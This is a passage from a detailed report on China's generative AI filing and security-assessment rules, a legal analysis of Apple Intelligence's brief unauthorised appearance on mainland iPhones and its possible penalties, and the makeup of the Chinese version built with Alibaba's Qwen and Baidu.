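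The company then submits the form with a security assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts for trying the service. Guangdong asks for 20 accounts, ten with the safety filters on and ten with them off, so that its testers can see both what a customer would see and what the model produces without the filters.

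If the provincial office is satisfied with the documents and its own tests, it forwards the application to the CAC. If not, it tells the company what to correct. The CAC has experts examine the material, consults other authorities such as the MIIT and the police, and tests the model again. If the service passes, it receives a filing number and is added to the list. A company that fails at this stage has to start the filing again, according to the Guangzhou government.

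崔 and colleagues estimate that preparation takes about five months before the official reviews: one for the data, two for training the model and two for adjusting it. Foreign companies can also complete the process. By the end of 2025, the CAC had accepted filings for a virtual assistant from Mercedes-Benz, a customer service bot from Tesla and a voice assistant from Volvo, the first products from foreign companies on its list.

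### What the security assessment measures

The Interim Measures require a security assessment but do not describe it. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards agency issued in April 2025. It took effect on 1 November. The standard grew out of TC260-003, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a technical document by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended and not compulsory, but an applicant can hardly ignore this one in practice, since its introduction gives support for filing as one of its purposes.

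The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The remaining two are that answers in sensitive uses, such as medical advice, could be dangerously wrong or useless.

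Checks begin with the training data. Before collecting material from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider takes a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful, the provider may not collect from that source. The provider samples again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters everything it intends to use. Foreign data is allowed if the provider combines it "reasonably" with domestic data, but SAMR gives no ratio.

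To test the model's answers, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and every language the service supports, and updates it monthly. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. Human reviewers check one sample of answers, and software checks another using keywords or a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories).

A model that refused every question would do very well on this test, so the provider needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, which means a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid Chinese politics altogether.

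| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
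| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90 per cent pass rate and the 5 per cent limit on bad sources are in the main text of the standard. The other figures are in an annex of reference methods, which gives them less formal weight. TC260 had set the same thresholds in the main text of its 2024 document.

SAMR left out two of TC260's earlier requirements. TC260 had told providers to use a model already on file if they built on another company's, and to take action, such as suspending a user, after three harmful inputs in a row or five in a day. The current text does not mention filed base models and lets the provider set the number of inputs. Leaving out the base-model requirement probably changed little for applicants, since 崔 and colleagues, who worked with the new standard, still list building on an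 unfiled foreign open-source model among the common errors.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider draws 1,000 questions from its bank and human reviewers find 120 of the answers unacceptable. The pass rate is 880 ÷ 1,000, or 88 per cent. The model fails because the minimum is 90 per cent, which allows at most 100 unacceptable answers.

The model would still fail if the software flagged only 80 answers in its own sample, a score of 92 per cent, because it has to pass both tests. Blocking the 120 bad answers before a customer could see them would not help either, since SAMR defines generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The provider would have to improve the model itself and test it again.

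Bad luck is unlikely to explain a score two or more percentage points below the 90 per cent minimum. If exactly 90 per cent of a model's answers are acceptable in the long run, its score on 1,000 independent questions will typically vary by about one percentage point, and it will score 88 per cent or less in only about one attempt in 50. But it would still score below 90 per cent in nearly half of its attempts, so a careful developer aims well above the minimum.

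### Labels for the content and a permit for the phone

Article 12 has required providers to label generated images and videos since 2023. More detailed rules, with a compulsory technical standard, took effect in September 2025. Under these rules, content that could mislead people needs a visible or audible notice, such as a line of text on a picture. Generated files also need a hidden label in their metadata, the information stored alongside the content, that marks them as AI-generated and identifies the provider. On a phone, the software has to add the hidden label when it creates a picture, because the picture may never pass through the provider's servers.

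Before a manufacturer can sell a new phone model for use on China's public networks, it must obtain a separate network access permit from the MIIT, which checks that the device meets technical standards for connecting to them. The permit covers the hardware model and does not cover what an AI feature may write or draw. An iPhone can therefore be legal to sell in Shanghai even if Apple Intelligence is not yet cleared for use on it.

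The MIIT separately licenses online services. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. It told developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China, including one from the MIIT (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*).

### When the model runs on the phone

Many of these duties are easiest to meet when the provider runs the model on its own servers, where it can check each request, stop an answer halfway and cut off a user. Article 14 relies on this control, because it requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. An on-device model can work without an internet connection, and the question and answer may never leave the phone, in which case the provider cannot see the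 answer or remove it.

Article 2 has always applied to on-device models as well as those in data centres, as long as the public can use them. In 2024, TC260 expected providers to check the user's input in every conversation, but it included no clause on on-device models. Phone makers had to work out for themselves how to check input on devices they did not control.

SAMR gave the first specific answer in section 6.7 of the 2025 standard. The user must activate the service through an official channel before first using it, which gives the provider one point of control before the model can work offline. The phone must also contain a security module that checks the model's output, using a keyword list or similar means, and keeps a log. The provider must send the phone new security rules whenever it is online, update the keyword list regularly, fix security flaws promptly, and repeatedly remind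 users who have gone a long time without a major update.

The provider does not have to read people's conversations. The phone must either be able to upload its log or let someone export it from the device, so a company can design the service to keep the log on the phone. This matters for Apple, which has based much of its case for on-device AI on privacy. The standard requires staff to monitor the service, but it describes their work as tasks such as following government policy and analysing complaints. An assessor of an on-device service checks that the activation, filtering, logging and update mechanisms exist.

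A keyword list is a cruder filter, which can miss a harmful answer in unusual wording and block a harmless one that contains a listed word. To compensate, the standard requires the model to be tested before release, but a model can pass with up to one unacceptable answer in ten, and nobody at the company will see most of the answers it gives afterwards.

In October 2025, days before the standard took effect, 赛迪研究院, a research institute under the MIIT, published *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究*, a study of the security risks and governance of on-device AI models. It covers phone assistants, smart homes and industrial devices, and calls for a wider system of laws, industry standards, company controls and user education. Its recommendations were advice to policymakers and did not bind phone makers or the CAC.

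The CAC itself had not cleared a model made specifically for smartphones before July 2026, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). On 15 July it announced seven on-device services, including Apple's. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) names the other companies as Samsung, Huawei, Vivo, Oppo, Xiaomi and ZTE, whose Nubia brand appears in Caixin's list. The announcement, 网信中国's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), cites the Interim Measures as its basis and mentions no separate rules for phones, so the CAC apparently fitted on-device models into the existing procedure.

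The Next Web noted in March that Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo had been aggressively adding AI features to their phones while Apple waited. Some of those features could have relied on filed models running on servers, for which the procedure was already familiar. It is less clear how regulators had treated features that ran entirely on the phone.

### Censorship, delay and legal certainty

The standard's own list of risks supports the argument that the system is a form of censorship, because an answer that "harms the national image" counts against a model in the same way as one that promotes terrorism. According to The Next Web, the CAC's evaluation covers sensitive political and social questions, and Alibaba's model for Apple has to include a real-time filter.

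Defenders can point out that most of the 31 risks have nothing to do with protecting the state, and that the standard gives users practical protections. For example, a provider that trains its model on what people type must let them opt out within four clicks, and every provider must offer a way to complain. But the single pass rate weakens this argument. The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk but only 20 on privacy. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could fail all 20 on privacy and lose only one percentage point. If it failed all the questions on the eight "core values" risks, which must number at least 400, it would lose at least 20 points and could not pass.

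In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, concedes that the 2024 document was not compulsory and that its effect would depend on how regulators and companies used it. But Jia argues that the document was the first from a national body to set out what an AI security assessment should examine, and that China could improve the system from there. Jia is hardly a neutral judge, since the name appears among the drafters of both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard. Still, published thresholds do let a company check whether its model would fail before it applies.

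Guangdong asks for at least 200 blocked keywords for each of 17 risks, according to 崔 and colleagues, whereas the standard suggests only 100 for each of the nine discrimination risks. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘, 2025), a law article on the algorithm filing, criticises the filing's disputed legal nature, unclear scope and poor public disclosure, and proposes treating it only as a record of facts. The objection applies more strongly to the generative AI filing. Although the Chinese word for it, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, a company that needs one cannot lawfully launch without it, so the press has good reason to call it approval.

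The number of generative AI services on file almost doubled in ten months. It stood at 439 at the end of June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Another 72 services joined the 796 already on file in March and April 2026, bringing the total to 868, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Some local governments pay companies to complete the process. Shanghai's Xuhui district, for example, offers up to 5 million yuan per company for filings and registrations. The CAC was clearly able to process many applications while Apple waited, but the totals don't show how long each applicant took or how many gave up.

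Regulators may also be unable to enforce these requirements once a service is running. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard by a research centre at Georgetown University, questions in its introductory note whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A provider must repeat its security assessment after every important update, but it organises that assessment itself.

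## Did the March appearance break Chinese law, and what could the penalty have been?

Apple probably broke the Interim Measures, because the public could use a generative AI service that had not passed its security assessment. But the breach was minor, and the most likely penalty was a warning. A large fine would have required something more, such as proof that Apple had unlawfully sent personal data abroad. No penalty or official comment is publicly known.

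### You Yunting's argument

The argument that Apple broke the law comes from You Yunting, an intellectual property lawyer at Debund Law Offices in Shanghai, whom the South China Morning Post quoted after the appearance. According to Abdullahi, who reproduces the newspaper's account, You Yunting said that Apple had pushed the feature to Chinese users before completing the security evaluation and the algorithm filing. The lawyer said this "could be deemed as providing service without fulfilling legal compliance obligations", which put Apple at risk of administrative penalties that regulators can impose without going to court. The newspaper also reported the lawyer's view that the release could have violated data protection rules.

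Some of the coverage stated this cautious claim more firmly. Abdullahi attributes the warning to "industry experts" but names only one. The Next Web wrote that all generative AI models must pass a security evaluation and complete algorithm filing before users can access them. This overstates the requirement, because Article 17 of the Interim Measures does not cover every service, and the algorithm filing can follow the launch.

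Apple did not answer You Yunting's legal argument, but it conceded the facts behind it by telling Ma that it was still engaged in the regulatory process. Whether Apple broke the law depends on whether a fault that lasted a few hours counts as providing a service, and on which duties Apple had to meet before providing one.

### Whether Apple provided a service to the public

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public", in the English text from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The official Chinese text uses 提供, the ordinary verb for "provide" or "supply". Neither version requires a minimum number of users, a minimum duration or a formal launch for the rule to apply.

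Apple's best reply would be that a company provides a service only when it chooses to offer one. Other articles give this some support. Article 9 requires a provider to sign a service agreement with registered users, Article 10 to disclose whom the service is for, and Article 13 to keep the service safe, stable and continuous, so the drafters evidently had in mind a company that knows it has customers. Until that night, Apple's work had also fallen under the exemption for AI that a company has not offered to the public.

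The reply is not very convincing. The people who found the switch were ordinary owners of mainland iPhones, not employees or invited testers, and some of them downloaded the model from Apple's servers and used it. If a service fell outside the rules simply because it had no service agreement or public announcement, a company could escape one duty by neglecting another. The rules also cover public tests, and the March appearance was much more like a public test than like research inside a company.

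The short duration doesn't help Apple much either. The 2022 rules on algorithms count the filing deadline from the day a provider begins its service, which makes sense only if the service legally exists from that day. A regulator could reasonably treat three hours of availability as a very short service, and would find it harder to conclude that there was no service at all.

### The security assessment

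You Yunting's point about the security assessment is the stronger of the two. Under Article 17, providers must follow "relevant state provisions" for the assessment. One set of these provisions dates from 2018 and is available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Under Article 7 of those rules, a provider must submit its assessment report before it brings a new service online or adds a new function. A company that submits the report afterwards has missed the deadline, even if it quickly withdraws the service.

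Apple could argue that Article 17 did not apply to it. The 2018 rules describe services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity" mainly through examples such as forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and live streaming. They also cover other services that give the public a channel to express opinions or that could incite people to particular activities. A tool that shortens emails or removes strangers from photos is not much like a forum. If Article 17 did not apply, Apple would still have owed its users the general duties in the Interim Measures, but it would not have needed the assessment.

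The CAC's later filing of Apple Intelligence is evidence against this objection, but it is not conclusive. Apple had submitted the service itself, and an applicant who wants a quick decision has little reason to dispute whether it needs one. But Apple had acted for more than a year as though it needed clearance, so it would have been awkward to argue in April 2026 that clearance was unnecessary.

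Apple's application had reportedly been with the CAC since at least June 2025, so Apple may have submitted an assessment report on the Chinese version well before March. If the phones were running that version, Apple had released a service that was still under review. It seems more likely that a failed region check gave them the international version, which any such report would not have covered. In that case, the public had access to foreign models that, as far as anyone knows, the Chinese authorities had never tested.

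The 2018 rules are lenient on companies that miss the assessment. Under Article 12, regulators who discover the omission must tell the company to carry one out. They publish a notice that the service carries security risks and place it under supervision and inspection only if the company refuses. They punish other unlawful activity under other laws. Apple had already taken the service down and was already in the approval process, so a notice would have changed little.

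### The algorithm filing

The ten-day rule seriously weakens the other half of You Yunting's argument. Article 24 of the 2022 rules, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), requires a provider to file its algorithm "within 10 working days of providing services". If the service began on 31 March, Apple had until the middle of April to file, but it withdrew the features on the first morning. As Article 24 is worded, Apple had not yet missed the deadline, and after that it seems to have had no obligation to file an algorithm for a service that no longer existed.

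You Yunting may have been using "algorithm filing" loosely, as the press often does, to mean the whole approval procedure. The conclusion would then hold, since Apple had no generative AI filing. But the Interim Measures do not mention the generative AI filing, so a regulator would have had to base its case on the security assessment.

The 2022 rules provide a fine for failing to file an algorithm on time, but Apple probably did not miss that deadline. It probably did fail to carry out a security assessment, for which Article 32 of the rules merely refers the regulator to other laws.

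### An accident as a defence

Neither Article 17 nor Article 21, the penalty article, depends on whether the provider meant to launch. The accident therefore does not exempt the appearance from the rules, but it matters a good deal in deciding any punishment.

The Cybersecurity Law, which the Interim Measures name as one of their legal bases, has explicitly provided for leniency since its amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that the new Article 73 lets authorities reduce or waive penalties that meet the conditions of the Administrative Penalty Law, for example when a violation is minor, is the company's first, or has been corrected. Apple could have cited all three grounds. Although it did not apologise, it fixed the fault within hours and told the press that the service was not officially available, and no harm was reported.

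Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law goes further by barring regulators from punishing a minor violation that the offender corrected promptly and that caused no harm. It also bars them from punishing a party that can prove it was not at fault, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. Apple would have had difficulty proving that. Nobody outside the company is known to have interfered with its software, and a mistake in its own region check looks like carelessness, which is a kind of fault even when nobody intended the result. Apple would also have had to explain to the regulator what went wrong, which it has never done publicly. It would have been much easier for Apple to argue that it corrected the violation promptly, and that defence would probably have been sufficient.

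### Data sent abroad and foreign services

You Yunting's remark about data protection raises a separate and potentially more expensive issue. This issue arises only for requests that went to a server outside the mainland, because requests handled on the phone export no data.

Google is the least likely to have received users' data, since the mainland blocks it. Users who listed the features they saw that night did not include ChatGPT. Private Cloud Compute is the more plausible route, because some ordinary requests, such as rewriting a long text, may need it. Apple's promise not to keep the data reduces the danger to the user but does not settle the legal question, because sending personal information out of the country is an export even if the recipient keeps it for only a few seconds.

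Under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a company that sends personal information abroad generally needs the person's separate consent and a recognised legal route, such as a standard contract or a security assessment by the CAC. Apple may have had such arrangements for its other services, but it is doubtful that they covered a feature it was not supposed to be offering. Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes the provider responsible for any personal information involved, and Article 11 forbids the provider from unlawfully passing users' input to others.

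The Cybersecurity Law adds little here. Article 39 requires companies to store personal information inside China, but it applies only to operators of critical information infrastructure. In CSET's translation, the law defines this as systems, such as power, transport and communications networks, whose failure or data leaks could severely harm the country. An optional tool for rewriting messages hardly qualifies, whatever the status of Apple's other systems. Chambers' *Key Points of China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments* explains that, for unlawful data exports in general, the amended law leaves the penalties to other legislation.

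A working connection to ChatGPT would have raised a second problem, because OpenAI's service is not approved in the mainland. Apple could not have left the responsibility entirely to OpenAI, because Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines providers to include those who supply generative AI through a programming interface "and other means". A regulator could read that to cover both the company that runs a chatbot and the company that builds it into a phone. This remains hypothetical without evidence that any mainland user reached ChatGPT that night.

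### What the penalty could have been

Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, the CAC could have called for technical measures against the international version as a foreign service, but Apple removed the features first.

Article 21 sets out the penalties for providers. If the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law or another law or administrative regulation already punishes the conduct, the regulator applies it. Otherwise, the regulator can issue a warning or a public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. It can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. Article 21 itself provides for no fine. The April 2023 draft included fines and the termination of a service, but the regulators removed both from the final version, as the accounting and consulting firm PwC noted that August.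 PwC read the change as a preference for guiding companies towards correction first.

The answer therefore depends on whether another law applies. The Cybersecurity Law now mentions AI, but according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the new article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power. It does not authorize regulators to fine a company for launching too early.

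The law's larger fines are in Article 61. For an ordinary network operator, they start at 10,000 yuan and rise if the company refuses to correct the problem or harms cybersecurity. The amendments raised the maximum to 2 million yuan, about $286,000, for "severe consequences" such as a large-scale data leak. These fines apply to breaches of Articles 23 and 27, which require operators to secure their networks by keeping out attackers, keeping logs and having an emergency plan. Offering an AI service without a security assessment is a different failing. To use Article 61 against Apple, a regulator would have had to argue that letting the wrong software through was itself a lapse in network security, which is a possible but strained reading of the article.

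Article 62 is a somewhat closer fit. It punishes companies that do not immediately deal with security defects "or other risks" in their products, or that fail to inform users and the authorities promptly. Apple dealt with the bug within hours. It is not known whether Apple also told the authorities, or whether they would have considered a faulty region check a security risk.

| Provision | Usual first step | If the company refuses or the case is serious |
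|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, Article 21, where no other law applies | Warning or public criticism, order to correct | Suspension of the service, no fine |
| 2022 algorithm rules, Article 31 | Warning or public criticism, order to correct | Pause on information updates and a fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | Order to correct, warning, possible fine of 10,000–50,000 yuan | 50,000–500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million after a large data leak |
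| Cybersecurity Law, Article 62 | Order to correct, warning | 50,000–500,000 yuan, with the higher fines of Article 61 for some breaches |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66 | Order to correct, warning, confiscation of unlawful income | Up to 1 million yuan for refusing, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases |

The Cybersecurity Law has a higher tier of fines, from 2 million to 10 million yuan, for "exceptionally severe consequences". The Library of Congress describes this as a maximum for operators of critical infrastructure. CSET's translation leaves unclear whether the tier also covers ordinary operators, because the sentence refers to their duties too, although its only example is critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The distinction made no practical difference to Apple, because the fault disabled nothing. The amended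 Article 77 made no practical difference either, because it lets China freeze the assets of foreign parties that endanger its cybersecurity only after grave consequences.

Managers can also be fined. Under Article 61, those directly responsible face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the company has refused to correct the problem or harmed cybersecurity, and up to 1 million yuan in the most severe cases.

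Only the last row of the table contains a fine large enough to matter to a company of Apple's size. To impose it, a regulator would have had to show that Apple mishandled personal information and that the circumstances were serious. A few hours of requests from an unknown number of people, most of whom probably tried the feature out of curiosity, would be weak grounds for that. The maximum fines are therefore a poor guide to what Apple risked. A warning under Article 21 fits the facts much better, and Apple had already done what an order to correct the problem would have required.

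A formal warning could still have been unwelcome because Apple was asking the CAC to approve the same product. Under Article 19, the authorities can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms during an inspection. The CAC's control over the launch date gave it more influence over Apple than a 100,000 yuan fine could have.

### Enforcement against other companies

Chinese regulators do enforce these rules against AI services. In the south-western city of Chongqing, local internet regulators penalised four AI providers for violating the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. The regulators disclosed the cases in a half-yearly enforcement report. Their use of both sets of rules is consistent with Article 21, under which a breach of the Interim Measures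 can be punished under an older law.

The Chongqing cases are only a rough comparison. They covered content violations as well as illegal services, so a missing filing may not have been the main complaint in all four. Apple's position was also unusual, since it had an application pending and had withdrawn the service by the morning of 31 March, before any regulator is known to have asked. The withdrawal was in effect a self-imposed version of what happened in July 2023, when developers of ChatGPT apps lost distribution because an app store removed them.

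### The outcome for Apple

The next public decision about Apple Intelligence in China, the filing in July 2026, was favourable, so the CAC evidently did not regard the events of March as a reason to keep Apple out.

The regulator may still have thought Apple had done something wrong. The July decision was about the Chinese version, and the phones in March were probably running something else. Regulators can also deal with a company without leaving much public trace. Under Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, they can summon its legal representative or a senior manager to discuss a security incident and require changes. They could have done this in April, accepted a private explanation, or decided that the matter was too small to pursue. Under the leniency provisions, an offence can go unpunished if the offender quickly corrects it, though it remains an offence.

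## How does the Chinese version differ, and who supplies its models?

The Chinese version of Apple Intelligence runs mainly on Apple's own models, which Apple adapted for the mainland. Alibaba's Qwen replaces ChatGPT, and Baidu has a small part in image search. Mainland iPhones also download a security component that local rules require, and the first release leaves out Apple's newest features.

### From Baidu to Alibaba

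Apple originally chose Baidu as its main Chinese partner, but their talks reportedly faltered in late 2024. According to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI*, Baidu's models fell short of Apple's requirements, and by February 2025 Alibaba had become the main partner while Baidu kept a supporting role. This explanation comes from press reports, not from the companies.

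Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the company's part at a conference in Dubai that February. He said that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and that "in the end they chose to do business with us". The remark appears in The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, a Reuters story from August 2026.

Apple did not name its partner, Qwen, in an official document until August 2026, in a Mac help page that it published briefly (王, 2026). Apple formally confirmed the partnership on 31 October, according to the same article, *牵手阿里千问，苹果智能即将登陆中国市场 迟到两年多，能否借AI撬动换机需求？*.

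Baidu confirmed in July 2026 that it was involved, but its share of the work is harder to establish. In November 2025, iTiger's *Apple (AAPL.US) Feedback Form Leak Suggests Apple Intelligence May Soon Launch* predicted that Baidu's technology would support Siri and visual intelligence, while Alibaba's model would moderate content. The plan seems to have changed. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026) that Baidu mainly handles image search within visual intelligence, while Qwen handles understanding and generating text. If so, Baidu's role is roughly the one Google has abroad.

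### Apple's own model for China

Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported in August 2026 that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support. Neither company responded to Reuters' questions. Apple's October statement that the features run on its own models supports part of this account, but the claim that Alibaba helped with the training still rests on Reuters' sources. 爱范儿 describes the on-device models as versions of the Apple Foundation Models, Apple's in-house family, customised for mainland users.

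A model can be Apple's own without Apple training it from scratch. An earlier article, 爱范儿's *国行iPhone用上AI不远了，揭秘苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026), points out that Apple developed its latest international models with Google, using technology from Google's Gemini. Alibaba could similarly have supplied Chinese text, computing power or safety testing. Apple could also have used a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one that fits on a phone. These two possibilities are informed guesses, because Reuters did not establish what the Chinese model started from or whether it was Qwen.

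The filings also do not show whether Apple's model is derived from Qwen. Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Alibaba's image model, Tongyi Wanxiang, each have their own filing number. 极果's *国行Apple智能来了！* (2026), a consumer guide to the release, takes this to mean that Apple's and Alibaba's models are separate, at least for regulatory purposes. But an Apple model derived from Qwen would have needed its own filing too.

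Mainland phones may also start with a smaller model than some phones abroad. Apple's current international model family includes on-device models with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, though the larger one uses only 1 to 4 billion for each request. In August, 快科技's *iOS 27代码确认：国行AI功能要上线了！iPhone 15 Pro及以上都能用* (2026) reported that the more powerful on-device model would need 12 gigabytes of memory and further review in China.

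### Which phones get the Chinese version

爱范儿 lists three situations in which a device uses the mainland version, any one of which is enough:

- Its owner bought it in mainland China.
- It is in the mainland and signed in to an Apple Account with a mainland billing address.
- It is in the mainland and not signed in to any Apple Account.

The rule closely follows the old region check, but it now selects a version instead of blocking the feature. A Beijing resident with a mainland account and a phone from Hong Kong previously could not use Apple Intelligence at home, and now gets the Chinese version.

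爱范儿 reports that users of the mainland version of Apple Intelligence keep it when they go abroad, and MacDailyNews writes that phones with model numbers ending in CH/A stay locked to it.

### The path of a request

In the Chinese version, the Clean Up tool, which can remove a stranger from a photo, runs entirely on the iPhone, and Live Translation also runs there, according to 爱范儿. Apple promises that it neither stores nor has access to the personal data these features use. The phone must first download up to 7 gigabytes of data, as 中华网's *国行版苹果智能更新上线 需预留7GB存储空间* (2026) reported from the November beta. The download is about the same size abroad, but it takes up a noticeable share of the storage on a 128-gigabyte phone.

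The same person then asks Siri to explain a complicated PDF. If Siri predicts that Qwen would answer better, it can pass the request on once the user agrees. 中华网 found that the beta clearly tells users when a task will go to Qwen. Users can also choose Qwen directly to ask about something in front of the camera, or to write new text or create an image in Writing Tools. They can also leave the Qwen connection off. 爱范儿 learned that Apple uses several versions of Qwen and that these will change as Alibaba improves them.

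Users sign in to Qwen with a Qwen account or through Apple, which can hide their email address from Alibaba. Those who use a Qwen account can later see their requests in the Qwen app, which means that Alibaba keeps a history of those requests.

Apple's August guide for the Mac barred Alibaba from using submitted material to train or improve its models, according to MacRumors. The guide is the best evidence of what Alibaba may do with the data, but Apple withdrew it within a day and published no equivalent for the iPhone at the time. A ban on training also does not determine how long Alibaba may keep a request or whether the authorities could obtain it.

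The steps look much the same in countries with ChatGPT. Apple put the August guide on the page of its Chinese Mac manual that normally explains ChatGPT. After the withdrawal, 王 found that the ChatGPT text had returned. The main difference is in requests that are too large for the phone.

| Step | Mainland China | A country with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task, such as removing a stranger from a photo | Apple's model for China, on the phone | Apple's international model, on the phone |
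| Task too large for the phone | Apple has described no server of its own | Private Cloud Compute |
| Broad question or new text | Qwen, if the user agrees | ChatGPT, if the user agrees |
| Account with the outside company | Sign-in with Qwen or through Apple | Optional |
| Search for a matching image | Baidu | Google |

### Where the servers are

Secondary reports disagree about which servers handle cloud requests. MacDailyNews writes that requests go to local Chinese servers instead of Private Cloud Compute, but gives no source. 老铁说股 (2026) writes in *苹果AI国行采用端云协同，数据境内闭环合规* that they go to Alibaba Cloud's servers in the mainland and that all data stays in the country. 数码探索家 (2026) writes in *苹果AI接入阿里千问隐私怎么保？* that Private Cloud Compute does protect Chinese users. The last two are self-published posts, and the 数码探索家 post may have repeated Apple's description of the international service.

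Apple has not resolved the disagreement. 极果 found no details in the October announcement on where Apple and Alibaba process data, how they divide the work between phone and cloud, or exactly which steps use Qwen.

Private Cloud Compute is probably absent from the first release. 爱范儿 describes only two layers, Apple's models on the phone and Qwen in the cloud. 快科技 reported in August that features relying on computing power abroad would not launch. That report deserves some caution, because 快科技 also predicted screen recognition and actions across several apps, which Apple left out. Qwen's servers are very likely in mainland China, because Alibaba is based there and using servers there avoids the rules on exporting personal data.

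If that is right, Chinese users lose the privacy safeguards of Apple's servers as well as some computing power. They then have to process a long document on the phone or send it to Alibaba.

### The filter on the phone

Text in the fifth beta of iOS 27 mentions a required "security mechanism" from a local company, according to TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026). The phone downloads the mechanism and updates it automatically. The mechanism processes requests on the device without sending them to Apple or the local company. Apple collects some information anonymously and shares it in aggregate, but TechNode does not report what information Apple collects or who receives it.

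This closely matches the security module that the national standard requires to check an on-device model's output, so MacDailyNews has good reason to call the download a content filter, even though the reported text uses the vaguer term. The beta did not name the local company. Alibaba is the most likely candidate because iTiger and other outlets had expected it to handle moderation.

The promise that requests stay on the phone cannot cover those the user sends to Qwen, because Alibaba receives them on its own servers. Alibaba also has its own duty to keep illegal content out of the answers.

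The Chinese government must also approve ongoing model updates, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. This goes further than the published standard, which leaves such checks to the provider. It is unclear whether officials review every new version or only major ones. Reviewing every version would be hard to reconcile with the frequent changes to Qwen that 爱范儿 describes, unless Alibaba's separate filing covers them. It could also make Apple Intelligence in China fall behind the international version.

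Nobody outside the companies and the regulator knows exactly what the filter blocks. The standard's 31 risks give the categories, but Apple has not published a keyword list or examples of refused requests. It is also unclear whether the filter applies only to newly written text or would also stop the phone from summarising a private email on a forbidden subject, which would be much more intrusive. Developers could begin to test this in November by giving a mainland phone and a foreign one the same Chinese text.

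### What is included and what is missing

The first release contains most of the features that Apple introduced abroad in 2024 and 2025. Besides Writing Tools, Clean Up, Live Translation and visual intelligence, 凤凰网科技's *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026) found these in the November beta:

- **Mail and notifications:** summaries, suggested replies, priority sorting and a mode that lets through only urgent notifications
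- **Photos:** searches in ordinary language and automatically assembled films
- **Recordings:** summaries of transcribed calls and voice notes
- **Siri:** typed requests and better understanding of follow-up questions

Genmoji is included too, but the Bloomberg report expected its newer version to be missing and the text generation tools to be limited.

Siri AI is the largest omission. Apple presented it in *WWDC26* (2026) as "an entirely new version of Siri". It can see what is on the screen, search a person's messages and photos for context, and carry out tasks across several apps. Chinese users get the coloured light around the edge of the screen and the connection to Qwen, but not these abilities or the separate Siri app.

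Apple has explained only the delay on the iPad, Mac and other platforms, which it says still need approval. For Siri AI, the missing servers are a plausible explanation, because it uses models in Private Cloud Compute as well as on the phone. The same may be true of Image Playground, since IT之家's *苹果iOS 27新增提示：AI生图等任务会发送数据给谷歌云* (2026) lists a separate cloud model for creating and editing images among Apple's current international models. A general ban on AI images cannot be the reason, because Qwen can create them in Writing Tools.

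中华网 called the Chinese features fairly basic, but 爱范儿 argued that the old features should work better than they did at their first release abroad because both Apple's models and Qwen have improved a lot since 2024.

### Objections to the partnership

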